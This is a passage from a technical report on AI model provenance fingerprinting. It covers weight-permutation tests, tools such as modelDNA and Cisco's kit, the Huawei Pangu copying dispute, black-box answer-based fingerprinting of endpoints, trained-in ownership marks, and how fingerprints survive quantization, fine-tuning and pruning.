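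The proof relies on a layer's units being interchangeable. Random initialization and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike, so shuffling them before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. If model B has no connection to model A, a shuffled copy of A is just as likely to have come out of training as A itself, so A is no more likely to resemble B than its shuffled copies are. If someone fine-tuned B from A, B's units keep A's order, and the real A should resemble B far more than any shuffled copy does.

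The investigator picks any similarity measure, makes T shuffled copies of A, and counts how many of them score at least as high against B as the real A does. Leaving ties aside,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. Unrelated pairs get a value that low exactly 1 percent of the time. This rate is proven rather than measured on a benchmark, and it holds no matter how B was trained, so A's owner doesn't need to trust B's developer.

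Getting much smaller p-values this way would take a huge number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a shortcut. It pairs each unit in a layer of A with a similar unit in B, without using any unit twice, and checks whether the partners are in the original order. If d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's, and h is the number of units, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (h(h² − 1))

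For five units with partners in positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, Σ d² is 2 and r is 0.9. If the partners are in positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, Σ d² is 26 and r is −0.3. A standard formula converts r into a p-value, which becomes tiny when thousands of units have partners in matching positions. Fisher's method then combines the layers by comparing −2 Σ ln p with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer. Two layers with p-values of 0.01 each give a combined p-value of about 0.001.

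They tested 21 models that share the Llama-7B architecture, or 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The shortcut gave every related pair a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. It gave a p-value of 0.36 for the weights of Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, the independent reproduction that can look related when only settings files are compared. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

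This version of the test requires identical architectures, and someone can defeat it by shuffling B's units after fine-tuning. A second version avoids both problems. It pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different table of weights. Anyone shuffling the units would have to shuffle both tables the same way, so the two pairings still agree if the models are related. The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models. This version can also compare individual layers, and Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

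A low p-value doesn't show which model came first, and comparing two fine-tunes of the same parent will also produce one. The test treats distilled students with fresh starting weights as independent, whatever they learned from their teacher. It therefore fits the South Korean ministry's demand for completely reset weights better than Cisco's definition of provenance, which includes distillation.

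### How modelDNA scans a model

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, the tool that samples a model instead of downloading all of it, combines several of these measures. After reading the header of each weight file, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large table. A model with seven billion weights typically has 32 layers with seven such tables each, so at two bytes per weight the sample is about 235 megabytes, within the 100 to 300 megabytes they report.

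The tool computes the block positions from a fixed seed, the table's role (such as "query"), its layer and its size. It therefore samples the same positions in any two models whose tables have the same shape, even if the developers named the tables differently. The samples alone are then enough to estimate the cosine similarity. With half a million sampled weights, the estimate for two unrelated tables should differ from zero by only about 0.0014.

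A stored fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes and supports four signals:

- the layer-by-layer curves of standard deviations
- the short lists of scaling factors and biases in each layer
- the cosine similarity of the sampled weights
- the largest singular values of a selection of tables

The tool compares the new fingerprint with those of 37 base models. It averages each signal to get four numbers, s₁ to s₄, and converts them into a probability:

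p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄))

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the constant c and the weightings w₁ to w₄ on artificial examples. They don't allow negative weightings, so a higher similarity never reduces the probability. When the tool can't compute a signal, it uses that signal's average value among unrelated models, so that missing data doesn't look like evidence of derivation.

The tool reports a match only if p is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it abstains and labels the evidence "suggestive, not conclusive". It also declares a tie if two related base models come within 0.03 of each other. The eight possible verdicts include exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, likely merge and insufficient evidence. Each report shows the result alongside the scores of unrelated pairs, and the strongest conclusion in any report is that the weights are consistent with derivation.

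### What modelDNA's test can show

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 derived models whose parentage the publishing organizations had documented. They also tested it on 107 hard negatives, which paired a derived model with a parent from the wrong family or two parents from different families. All 13 derived models scored at least 0.94 against their true parent, which ranked first every time. The highest score among the unrelated pairs was 0.66, which is inside the range where the tool abstains, although the write-up describes that range as empty.

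Zero errors in 107 trials is compatible with a real error rate of up to 2.8 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, because (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁷ is about 0.05. The same calculation for 13 successes out of 13 only rules out a detection rate below about 79 percent. These figures overstate the strength of the results, because they assume independent trials and the 107 pairs reuse the same few models. The test is good evidence that the tool works on well-known families, but much weaker evidence that it would hardly ever make a false match among thousands of registry entries. Thirteen positive cases are also too few to check whether results reported with a probability of 0.94 are correct 94 percent of the time.

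The verdicts were less reliable than the rankings. The tool labeled one very light fine-tune a quantized copy because its cosine similarity to Llama 2 was 0.9998. For a merge of several Mistral fine-tunes, it identified only the correct family. Bin Adil and Aamir left two more derived models out of the scoring because they expected the tool to abstain on them. It did abstain on one, a 4-bit copy in a format it can't fully read. For the other, SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, it returned "no match" with a note about the different number of layers. A registry official who saw only that verdict might conclude that SOLAR-10.7B wasn't derived from another model.

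### Cisco's two-stage kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit first compares two models' architecture descriptions, which can be enough for it to report a match. If the descriptions leave room for doubt, the kit goes on to a second stage and compares five features of the weights:

- how the lists of numbers that represent different words are arranged relative to one another
- how large those lists are, which partly reflects how common each word was in training
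- the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning tends to leave alone
- how the overall size of the weights varies with depth
- the cosine similarity of sampled weights from matching layers

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 as the threshold for a match. It also compares vocabularies but leaves them out of the score, because unrelated models often share one. A user can compare two models directly or search for one in a database of about 150 base models.

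If the kit can't compute a feature, it leaves that feature out and gives the others more weight. ModelDNA instead fills in the average for unrelated models, which is more cautious. When only one feature is available and it happens to be high, the kit's score stays high, while modelDNA's moves toward the range for unrelated models.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and found four errors. These involved a much smaller distilled student and models whose developers had completely rebuilt the vocabulary for specialized training. By that description, all four errors were missed related pairs, and the kit made no false matches. With only 56 unrelated pairs, the real rate of false matches could still be as high as about 5 percent, though the benchmark does include difficult cases, such as independent reproductions and unrelated models with the same vocabulary.

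### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI used a fingerprint to accuse the Chinese company Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by its domestic competitor Alibaba. The accusation led to an international dispute. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained on its Ascend chips. China wants such chips to replace American ones that it has trouble buying, so the model also advertised the hardware.

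Yoon and colleagues made the accusation in the paper that introduced the standard-deviation curves. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks and each word passes through only a few of them, whereas Qwen2.5-14B has a single feed-forward network per layer. HonestAGI argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had copied Qwen's weights into a mixture-of-experts design and trained the resulting model further.

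The correlations between Pangu's and Qwen's attention curves were 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Their feed-forward curves were also very similar, while those of two Alibaba models differed considerably from each other. As a check, Yoon and colleagues examined Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and found that its attention curves still resembled the smaller model's.

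Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had developed Pangu in-house and trained it from scratch, not from anyone else's model. It acknowledged that some code followed common open-source practice, but said it had licensed and marked all such components properly. Efficient Ops's *Are Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen‑2.5 14B Model Really Identical?* reports that Huawei also pointed to its new way of grouping the experts. The new grouping doesn't rule out copying, because a developer can copy attention weights into a new design. Someone deleted HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

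A correlation of 0.927 is high enough to justify an investigation, but the method has several weaknesses as proof. Smooth curves correlate easily, and the comparison set is small. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, so even the highest score could be a one-in-66 coincidence. The accusers also chose which pair to single out, so nobody can attach a reliable probability to its score. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues attribute this range to natural variation among models with shared methods. Similar training recipes might therefore produce similar curves without copying, although Huawei and Alibaba are separate companies and would have less reason to share a recipe.

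The paper also contains a circular argument. It cites Huawei's claim to have trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and concludes that the fingerprint survives that much further training. But this follows only if Pangu came from Qwen, which the fingerprint was supposed to establish. The paper goes further and accuses Huawei of fabricating its technical report, but a correlation between weights can't show intent.

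Better tests exist, and both companies have published the weights. If Huawei copied Qwen's attention tables, comparing them directly by cosine similarity might still show it, and the second version of the test by Zhu and colleagues can compare models with different architectures layer by layer. Huawei could also support its denial with early checkpoints and training logs, the kind of evidence that cleared Upstage in South Korea. Bin Adil and Aamir reviewed the case in July 2026, listing the accusation, the denial and the deleted analysis, and noted that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. HonestAGI's curves alone make it a serious possibility that Huawei's model was derived from Qwen, but they don't prove it.

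## Fingerprints taken from a model's answers

An investigator without access to the weights can still test whether two endpoints give similar answers. The result is weaker evidence of shared weights than comparing the weights directly, because separately trained models can learn to answer similarly from similar text, and the same weights can produce different answers under different settings.

In nearly all of these tests, the investigator chooses questions that different models tend to answer differently, and often asks each one several times because a model's output is partly random. The investigator then turns the answers into measurements, such as a count of each word, and applies a decision rule. A buyer who doubts a single claim, such as "this endpoint runs Llama 3", can compare the endpoint with a trusted copy of Llama 3. A regulator looking for undeclared aliases doesn't know which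 model to compare with, so it needs a method that searches a list of models.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for checking a single claim. The investigator sends the same prompts to a trusted copy P and an endpoint Q, and measures how similar the answers to each prompt are. The similarity of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

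MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

Suppose two answers from P agree at 40 percent of positions on average, two answers from Q at 44 percent, and an answer from P and one from Q at 36 percent. The MMD is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.12. If Q ran the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be nearly equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To check whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the investigator can pool the answers, split them randomly into two groups, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give an MMD of at least 0.12, the difference is statistically significant.

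The number of answers needed depends on how much the models differ. Say model A answers "Name a bird" with "sparrow" 60 percent of the time and model B does so 30 percent of the time, and both otherwise answer "robin". For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level, the investigator needs about this many answers from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

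If B said "sparrow" half the time, the same formula would give 384. Investigators therefore usually ask many different questions, hoping that some will clearly separate the models.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each side of the comparison. With those 250 answers, the test's median rate of detecting an altered model, such as a quantized one, was 77.4 percent (its statistical power). In a harder version that compares characters instead of tokens, the test always told two different models apart unless both were Llamas. It separated Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B only 76 percent of the time. Finding no difference therefore doesn't prove that two endpoints run the same model.

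Differences between two endpoints' answers don't prove that the endpoints run different models. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024, 11 didn't match the weights Meta had published. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers also looked less varied, which a different sampling setting could cause without any change of model.

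In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got worse results from the same test. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually about 5 percent, which is no better than chance. They also measured large differences between copies of one model running on different serving software. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that allows for the many legitimate ways to serve a model. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints they tried.

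### Picking a model from a list

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, trained a classifier to identify the model behind an app. They wanted questions that different models would answer differently, but that the same model would answer similarly under different instructions. From about 50 candidates, they used a step-by-step search to choose eight that work well together. The candidates included "Who created you?", requests that a model should refuse, ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?", and sentences that mix several languages. Refusals are useful because their wording varies between models but depends little on an app's instructions.

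An existing language model converts each question and its answer into lists of numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight results into a prediction. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated apps with varied instructions and sampling settings, then tested it on apps with instructions and settings it hadn't seen. It identified the correct model among 42 versions 95.3 percent of the time. With only the first three questions, it reached 90 percent.

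A classifier like this always chooses a name from its list, even if the right model isn't on it. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a second version that turns the answers into a signature and looks for the most similar signature in a database. Anyone can add a new model's signature without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91 percent for models the network was trained on and 81 percent for models added later. The lower figure is more relevant to a registry, which would constantly have to add new models.

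The original classifier did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused the model with closely related ones such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. That mistake might help someone searching for aliases, because it points to a related model.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found that one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell" are enough. Parikh first sampled 94 models to count how often each one gives each answer. A candidate model's score for a new set of answers is

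Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer before, N is how many times Parikh sampled the candidate on that question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose an endpoint answers "petrichor". If model A gave that answer in six of eight samples, model B never did in eight, and V is 20, A's term is log(6.1/10) and B's is log(0.1/10). This one answer favors A by a factor of 61.

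With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method found the right model 92.5 percent of the time. It also identified all ten models that Parikh tested under code names on a second hosting service, although with only ten tests the true rate could be as low as 69 percent. Parikh hasn't tested whether it can recognize a model that isn't on the list.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models in four languages for things like a random number or a favorite color. He compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and two different models by 0.46. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test rejected 7.3 percent of same-model pairs and accepted 7.3 percent of different-model pairs.

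Parikh also cites two recent methods, IRIS and FLIPS, that prompt a model for random sequences. The table gives each method's reported results, which aren't directly comparable because each method was tested on distinguishing a different set of models.

| Method | What it asks for | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, fixed list | 8 chosen questions | 42 | 95.3% correct |
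| Pasquini and colleagues, models added later | 8 chosen questions | 42 | 81.3% correct |
| IRIS | 16 random digits, coin draws or sequences | 45 | 90% correct |
| FLIPS | Random binary sequences | 237 setups | 96% correct on a fixed list, 90% on an open one |
| Bruckner | One-word answers in four languages | 165 | 7.3% errors of each kind |
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 94 | 92.5% correct |
| Parikh | 96 one-word answers | 94 | 98.4% correct |

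### Family trees

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a formula from population genetics to work out how models are related. They treat an unfinished text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of it. If P₁(a|g) is the probability that model 1 continues text g with a, the similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

The sums cover all texts and continuations. For example, suppose both models continue "The cat sat on the" with "mat" half the time, but otherwise one writes "sofa" and the other "floor". Then S is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The distance between the models is −log S, about 0.69. A standard algorithm then builds a tree from all the distances.

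Yax and colleagues sampled each of 128 texts 32 times, for a total of 4,096 short queries per model. On five models descended from Mistral 7B, the method reproduced the family tree that their developers had disclosed. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped families correctly. But it also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together. These are separate families that learned from similar web text, so the tree reflects shared training data as well as shared weights.

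The same uncertainty affects a possible alias that Bruckner and Parikh both found. The American company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base model for it. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh used different questions and found that each was the other's closest match among the 94 models, but cautions that this doesn't prove derivation. Writer may have built Palmyra X5 from Qwen's weights, but training on Qwen's answers might also produce a close match. Writer could settle the question by letting someone compare the two models' weights.

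Models known to be related can also fail to match. NVIDIA made Llama-3.3 Nemotron Super 49B from one of Meta's Llama models, but Bruckner found that its answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. He attributes this to NVIDIA's extensive further training.

### Token probabilities and token counts

Some endpoints return each token's probability along with the text, which is much more informative than the text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token many times and tests whether its average log probability has changed. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A regulator could use it to check whether an endpoint has changed since its operator registered it. It's less suitable for finding aliases, because two hosts running the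 same weights on different equipment may return slightly different probabilities.

An investigator could look for traces of a model's weights if its endpoint returned probabilities for every token. A language model's last step multiplies an output matrix W by a list of activations h to give each token a score, Wh. With 100,000 tokens and 4,000 activations, every list of scores lies in the same 4,000-dimensional subspace, which depends only on W. (Converting scores to log-probabilities adds at most one dimension.) Two endpoints with the same output matrix therefore share a subspace regardless of their instructions, while separately trained models almost certainly don't. However, endpoints that return probabilities usually give them only for the few most likely tokens.

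An investigator who has a copy of the suspected model can also check an endpoint's text against the probabilities the copy assigns to it. *DiFR* describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and about 100 from the local copy, then ranks them all by their probability under the local copy. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so answers that cluster at one end of the ranking show that the endpoint differs from the local copy in some way.

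Providers charge by the token, so bills offer another clue. Models from different families split text differently, which can give the same message a different token count on each. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether these counts reveal a model's family. The method worked perfectly on the pairs used to develop it, but it could assess only half of the new pairs, and it recognized only half of the related pairs among those. Matching counts do suggest that two endpoints split and package text the same way.

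### Instructions, settings and routing

An operator can add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each question. In Parikh's tests on 14 models, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." reduced fingerprinting accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona reduced it by 9 to 16. Two-sample tests are more sensitive to these instructions. Parikh cites AgentProv, which found that hidden instructions caused Gao and colleagues' test to reject genuine models 67 percent of the time.

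Hidden text is often included in the billed token count. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 12 tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. But five other models gave the current date even though the user hadn't supplied it and no extra tokens were billed, so a normal bill doesn't rule out hidden instructions.

Sampling settings also change the answers. The most important is temperature, T, which changes each probability pᵢ to

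qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

If a model outputs "sparrow" with probability 0.6 and "robin" with probability 0.4 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "sparrow" to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always outputs "sparrow". An investigator should request the same temperature from both endpoints, but an operator can ignore the request.

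Many models can write out their reasoning before answering, and operators can turn this off. When Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards questions to many hosting companies, one endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2. But Kimi K2.5 endpoints from three other hosts did the same once Parikh turned off their reasoning, so the first endpoint was probably running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off.

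Quantization has a subtler effect because it shifts the model's output probabilities only slightly. The endpoints in Parikh's audit ranged from 16-bit to 4-bit precision, and 92 of the 96 still matched the model they claimed to run. A stricter two-sample test flagged 22 endpoints, including 18 of those 92, as different from other hosts of the same model. An investigator looking for aliases should therefore give more weight to which model is closest than to whether the answers are statistically identical.

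An endpoint may also route only some questions to another model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. If it diverts a fraction ε of them, the MMD is ε² times what a complete replacement would produce, so diverting 10 percent reduces it a hundredfold. Mei and colleagues report that their newer test can detect this level of substitution with a few hundred requests.

A dishonest operator might also recognize the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore tests each question separately and combines the p-values with the Cauchy method, which averages tan((0.5 − p)π). If the operator recognizes 19 of 20 questions, each with a p-value of 0.5, and misses one with a p-value of 0.001, the 19 terms are zero and the other is about 318. The average is then 15.9, which gives a combined p-value of 0.02, low enough to raise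 suspicion even though the operator missed only one question.

Parikh's audit also found what seems to be a real substitution, supported by three kinds of evidence. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched those of Google's Gemma 4, while Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates as a match. When asked what it was, the endpoint usually answered Gemma. Three test messages were counted as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as on Gemma 4, whereas Maverick's counts were 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. Within days, the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

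### Marks that an owner trains into a model

To help detect copies, a model's owner can train it before release to give chosen replies to secret questions. The owner can then ask a suspect endpoint those questions and count the expected replies. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to embed many of these fingerprints without making the model worse. Questions made of random characters are easy for a host to filter out, and training a model to give absurd replies to ordinary questions harms its performance.

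They instead choose replies that are sensible but uncommon. They rank the possible first tokens of a reply by probability, skip the top ones that together make up 80 percent of the probability, and pick one at random from the next k. For example, a marked model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for Germany's official language. With k = 3, they embedded 24,576 marks in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores.

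An unrelated model will sometimes give the expected reply by coincidence. Because the owner chooses secretly among k options, the probability of this is at most 1/k per mark. If the owner tests M marks and claims the model when more than m of them match, the chance of a false match is at most

exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²]

Raising m reduces false matches but increases missed copies, because fine-tuning erases some marks. The table shows this trade-off for k = 3 and a copy that has a 55 percent chance of keeping each mark.

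| Marks tested (M) | Matches to exceed (m) | Chance of a false match, at most | Chance of missing the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 100 | 60 | Less than 1 in a million | 87% |
| 1,000 | 500 | Less than 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.1% |

Testing more marks reduces both kinds of error. Extra marks also serve as spares, because the host sees each question the owner asks and can block it afterwards. But a model with more marks loses a larger share of them during later fine-tuning.

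*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses error correction to make up for lost marks. It encodes an eight-character owner name as 192 bits and assigns each bit to an ordinary question with two plausible answers. The bits form 24 groups of eight. The owner can recover the name from any mix of e wrong groups and r unreadable ones where 2e + r ≤ 16, which allows up to eight wrong groups if all are readable, or up to 16 unreadable groups if none are wrong.

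Someone could abuse any such scheme by questioning a competitor's model and then claiming its answers as their own secret marks. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues require the owner to deposit a hash of the name and the secret key with a timestamping service before releasing the model. A regulator should probably ignore any mark unless its owner can show that it predates the dispute.

### Tracing a copy to a licensee

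An owner who licenses a model to several companies can mark each copy differently. If the model turns up on an unauthorized endpoint, its marks show which licensee's copy it came from, though not whether the licensee leaked it or someone stole it.

Licensees could try to defeat this by pooling their copies. If each mark appeared in only one copy, they could ask all their copies the same question and discard any reply that only one copy gave. Nasery and colleagues therefore add each mark to each copy with probability p, so some marks appear in several copies. The owner tests all M marks on the suspect endpoint, and each expected reply adds a point to every copy that carries that mark. The copy with the most points is the likely source.

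With M = 2,048 and p = 0.243, the source copy should score about Mp, or 498, and any other copy about Mp², or 121. If three licensees collude and refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, the endpoint still gives the replies for the marks all three copies share, about Mp³, or 29. Each colluder's copy then scores about 29, while an innocent licensee's copy scores about seven. In simulations with 2,048 licensed copies, the owner almost always caught at least one of three colluders with more than about 2,000 marks. Larger groups are harder to catch, but they have to run more copies of the model for every question.

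### What a model calls itself

Asking a model for its name is the simplest test, but the answer is weak evidence. Pasquini and colleagues found that SOLAR-10.7B called itself GPT-3, and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. *Some models don't identify with their official name* (2026) reports that 38 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once, and that DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77 percent of the time. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that about 60 percent of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1 percent of its answers.

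*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (Berczi and Kim, 2026) investigated reports that two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, were calling themselves Claude, Anthropic's model. In July 2026, Berczi and Kim asked each model who it was, without a system prompt. GLM gave its own name in all ten runs. Kimi K3 said it was Claude in four of ten runs on 17 July, but in none of 40 runs on 20 July. Berczi and Kim suspect that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers.

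A system prompt can change the name even more easily. When Berczi and Kim added the line "You are Kimi", every other model they tested with it, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, called itself Kimi in all ten runs.

The name a model gives itself might still reveal something about its training. Berczi and Kim cite Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot distilled millions of exchanges with Claude, which could explain Kimi's answers. But a model can also learn the name from the many Claude conversations on the web. Kimi K3 also didn't write much like Claude: on one set of questions, Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88 percent of its answers, compared with 11 percent for Kimi. Berczi and Kim conclude that the name isn't proof of distillation. It's even weaker evidence of copied weights, because a model can learn a name from text alone.

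In September 2024, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer released Reflection-70B, a fine-tuned Llama model, and claimed record benchmark scores. Outside testers couldn't reproduce them with the published weights. Users of a private endpoint for the model reported that it called itself Claude, but left out the word "Claude" when asked to repeat it. They suspected that the endpoint was passing their questions to Anthropic's model and filtering the name from the replies. The developers denied this.

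The Llama3-V dispute earlier that year involved more distinctive behavior. The developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had trained their model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using scans they hadn't published. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made many of the same mistakes. Llama3-V's code and settings also closely resembled MiniCPM's, and its developers withdrew it.

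## Which changes to a model a fingerprint survives

Each kind of fingerprint relies on some property of the model, which a developer's changes may or may not alter. Quantizing a model changes every weight slightly, while reordering its units moves the weights to different positions without changing the model's answers. A fingerprint can still identify a match after such a change lowers its score, as long as related models still score clearly above unrelated ones.

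### Format conversion and quantization

Converting a file without rounding keeps every weight, so any fingerprint should still match once the investigator lines the weights up correctly. However, the software that converts Llama-type models to GGUF, a popular format for running models at home, reorders the rows of the query and key tables. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA undoes the reordering before comparing weights. Without that correction, a tool would show little similarity in those tables, and its user might mistake an ordinary download for a disguised copy.

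Quantization changes the weights only slightly. The 4-bit Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent, while an unrelated model scored 0.003. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the weights, a score of 0.998 means the errors are about 6 percent as large as the weights, since √(1/0.998² − 1) is about 0.06. ModelDNA needed only 149 megabytes of the file to compute the score.

Deep quantization is hard to tell apart from light fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version fine-tuned for finance on five million tokens, and also got 0.998. At four bits or fewer, modelDNA labels a quantized copy a fine-tune, with a note that it may be either. It still identifies the right parent, which is enough for a recall. A registry that gives fine-tunes their own number but treats quantized copies as the original would need more information, which it could get by examining the weights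 directly. Four bits can encode only 16 values, so numbers repeat within each small block of a quantized table, even if someone later stores them with 16 bits. Fine-tuned weights don't normally show that pattern.

Tang and colleagues couldn't calculate the plain cosine similarity for copies quantized in the GPTQ format, because it packs its numbers differently. Their activity-based method, TrFP, requires only running the model. Its score averaged 0.88 on three GPTQ copies, compared with 0.25 for unrelated models.

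### Fine-tuning and long continued training

A short fine-tuning run leaves the weights almost where they were, but continued training on hundreds of billions of tokens moves them much further. Tang and colleagues measured this on six models derived from Llama 2 7B:

| Derived model | Tokens of further training | Cosine of all weights | HuRef's invariant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.994 |
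| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 |

Llemma's plain cosine similarity of 0.508 is strong evidence of a match, because unrelated models averaged only 0.034 in the same study. The common threshold of 0.5, which Llemma barely clears, is too high for this measure.

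HuRef's terms failed to identify the origin of the two most heavily trained models, whose scores are close to the average of 0.003 for unrelated models. One likely reason is that each term multiplies four tables, so changes to the tables compound. If each table kept a similarity of 0.5 to the original, the product would keep roughly 0.5⁴, or 0.06. However, *AttnDiff* (2026) reports 0.51 for HuRef's terms on both models, so the result seems to depend heavily on how a team sets up the calculation.

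Singular values hold up better. Wang and colleagues' GhostSpec gave Llemma a score of 0.95, though it gave an unrelated model, OPT-6.7B, 0.50. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint that uses both singular values and eigenvalues, which are related quantities. This fingerprint recognized all six fine-tuned Llama 2 models in the paper, while HuRef's two measures missed some.

TrFP gave all six models in the table scores of at least 0.999. Scores from other activity measures also stay high, but they don't show how much further training a model has had. Liu and colleagues' method compares groups of units that become active together. In their tests, Vicuna scored 0.60 against the chat version of Llama 2, while Code Llama scored 0.92 despite having over a thousand times as much further training.

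### Pruning

Developers prune a model to make it smaller or faster. The gentler form sets individual weights to zero, usually those that contribute least, and leaves every table the same shape. If a table's weights follow a bell curve, the smallest half account for about 7 percent of the sum of squares, so zeroing them leaves a cosine similarity of √0.93, or about 0.96, between the original and pruned tables. *AttnDiff* reports 0.956 to 0.962 for three copies of Llama 2 7B with individual weights removed. After developers removed 70 percent of the weights and retrained the rest, Wang and colleagues still measured 0.78.

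Structured pruning removes whole units, attention heads or layers, so the tables shrink. Researchers made the Sheared-LLaMA models by pruning Llama 2 7B to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights. Tang and colleagues found cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.03 between these models and their parent. Many of their rows came straight from Llama 2 but sit in different positions, so the comparison pairs them with the wrong rows. GhostSpec scored the two sizes at 0.89 and 0.90, probably because pruning by importance keeps the directions that a table stretches most. An investigator can also pair similar units before comparing them, as in Zhu and colleagues' second test.

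Heavy pruning can defeat activity measures as well. Liu and colleagues used a structured method to remove half the weights from Llama 2's chat version and from Vicuna. REEF, which compares activations directly, then scored 0.28 for Llama 2 and 0.001 for Vicuna, while Liu and colleagues' own method scored 0.50 and 0.68. They caution that pruning this severe can damage a model's abilities, so such a copy may not be worth selling.

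### Added and removed layers

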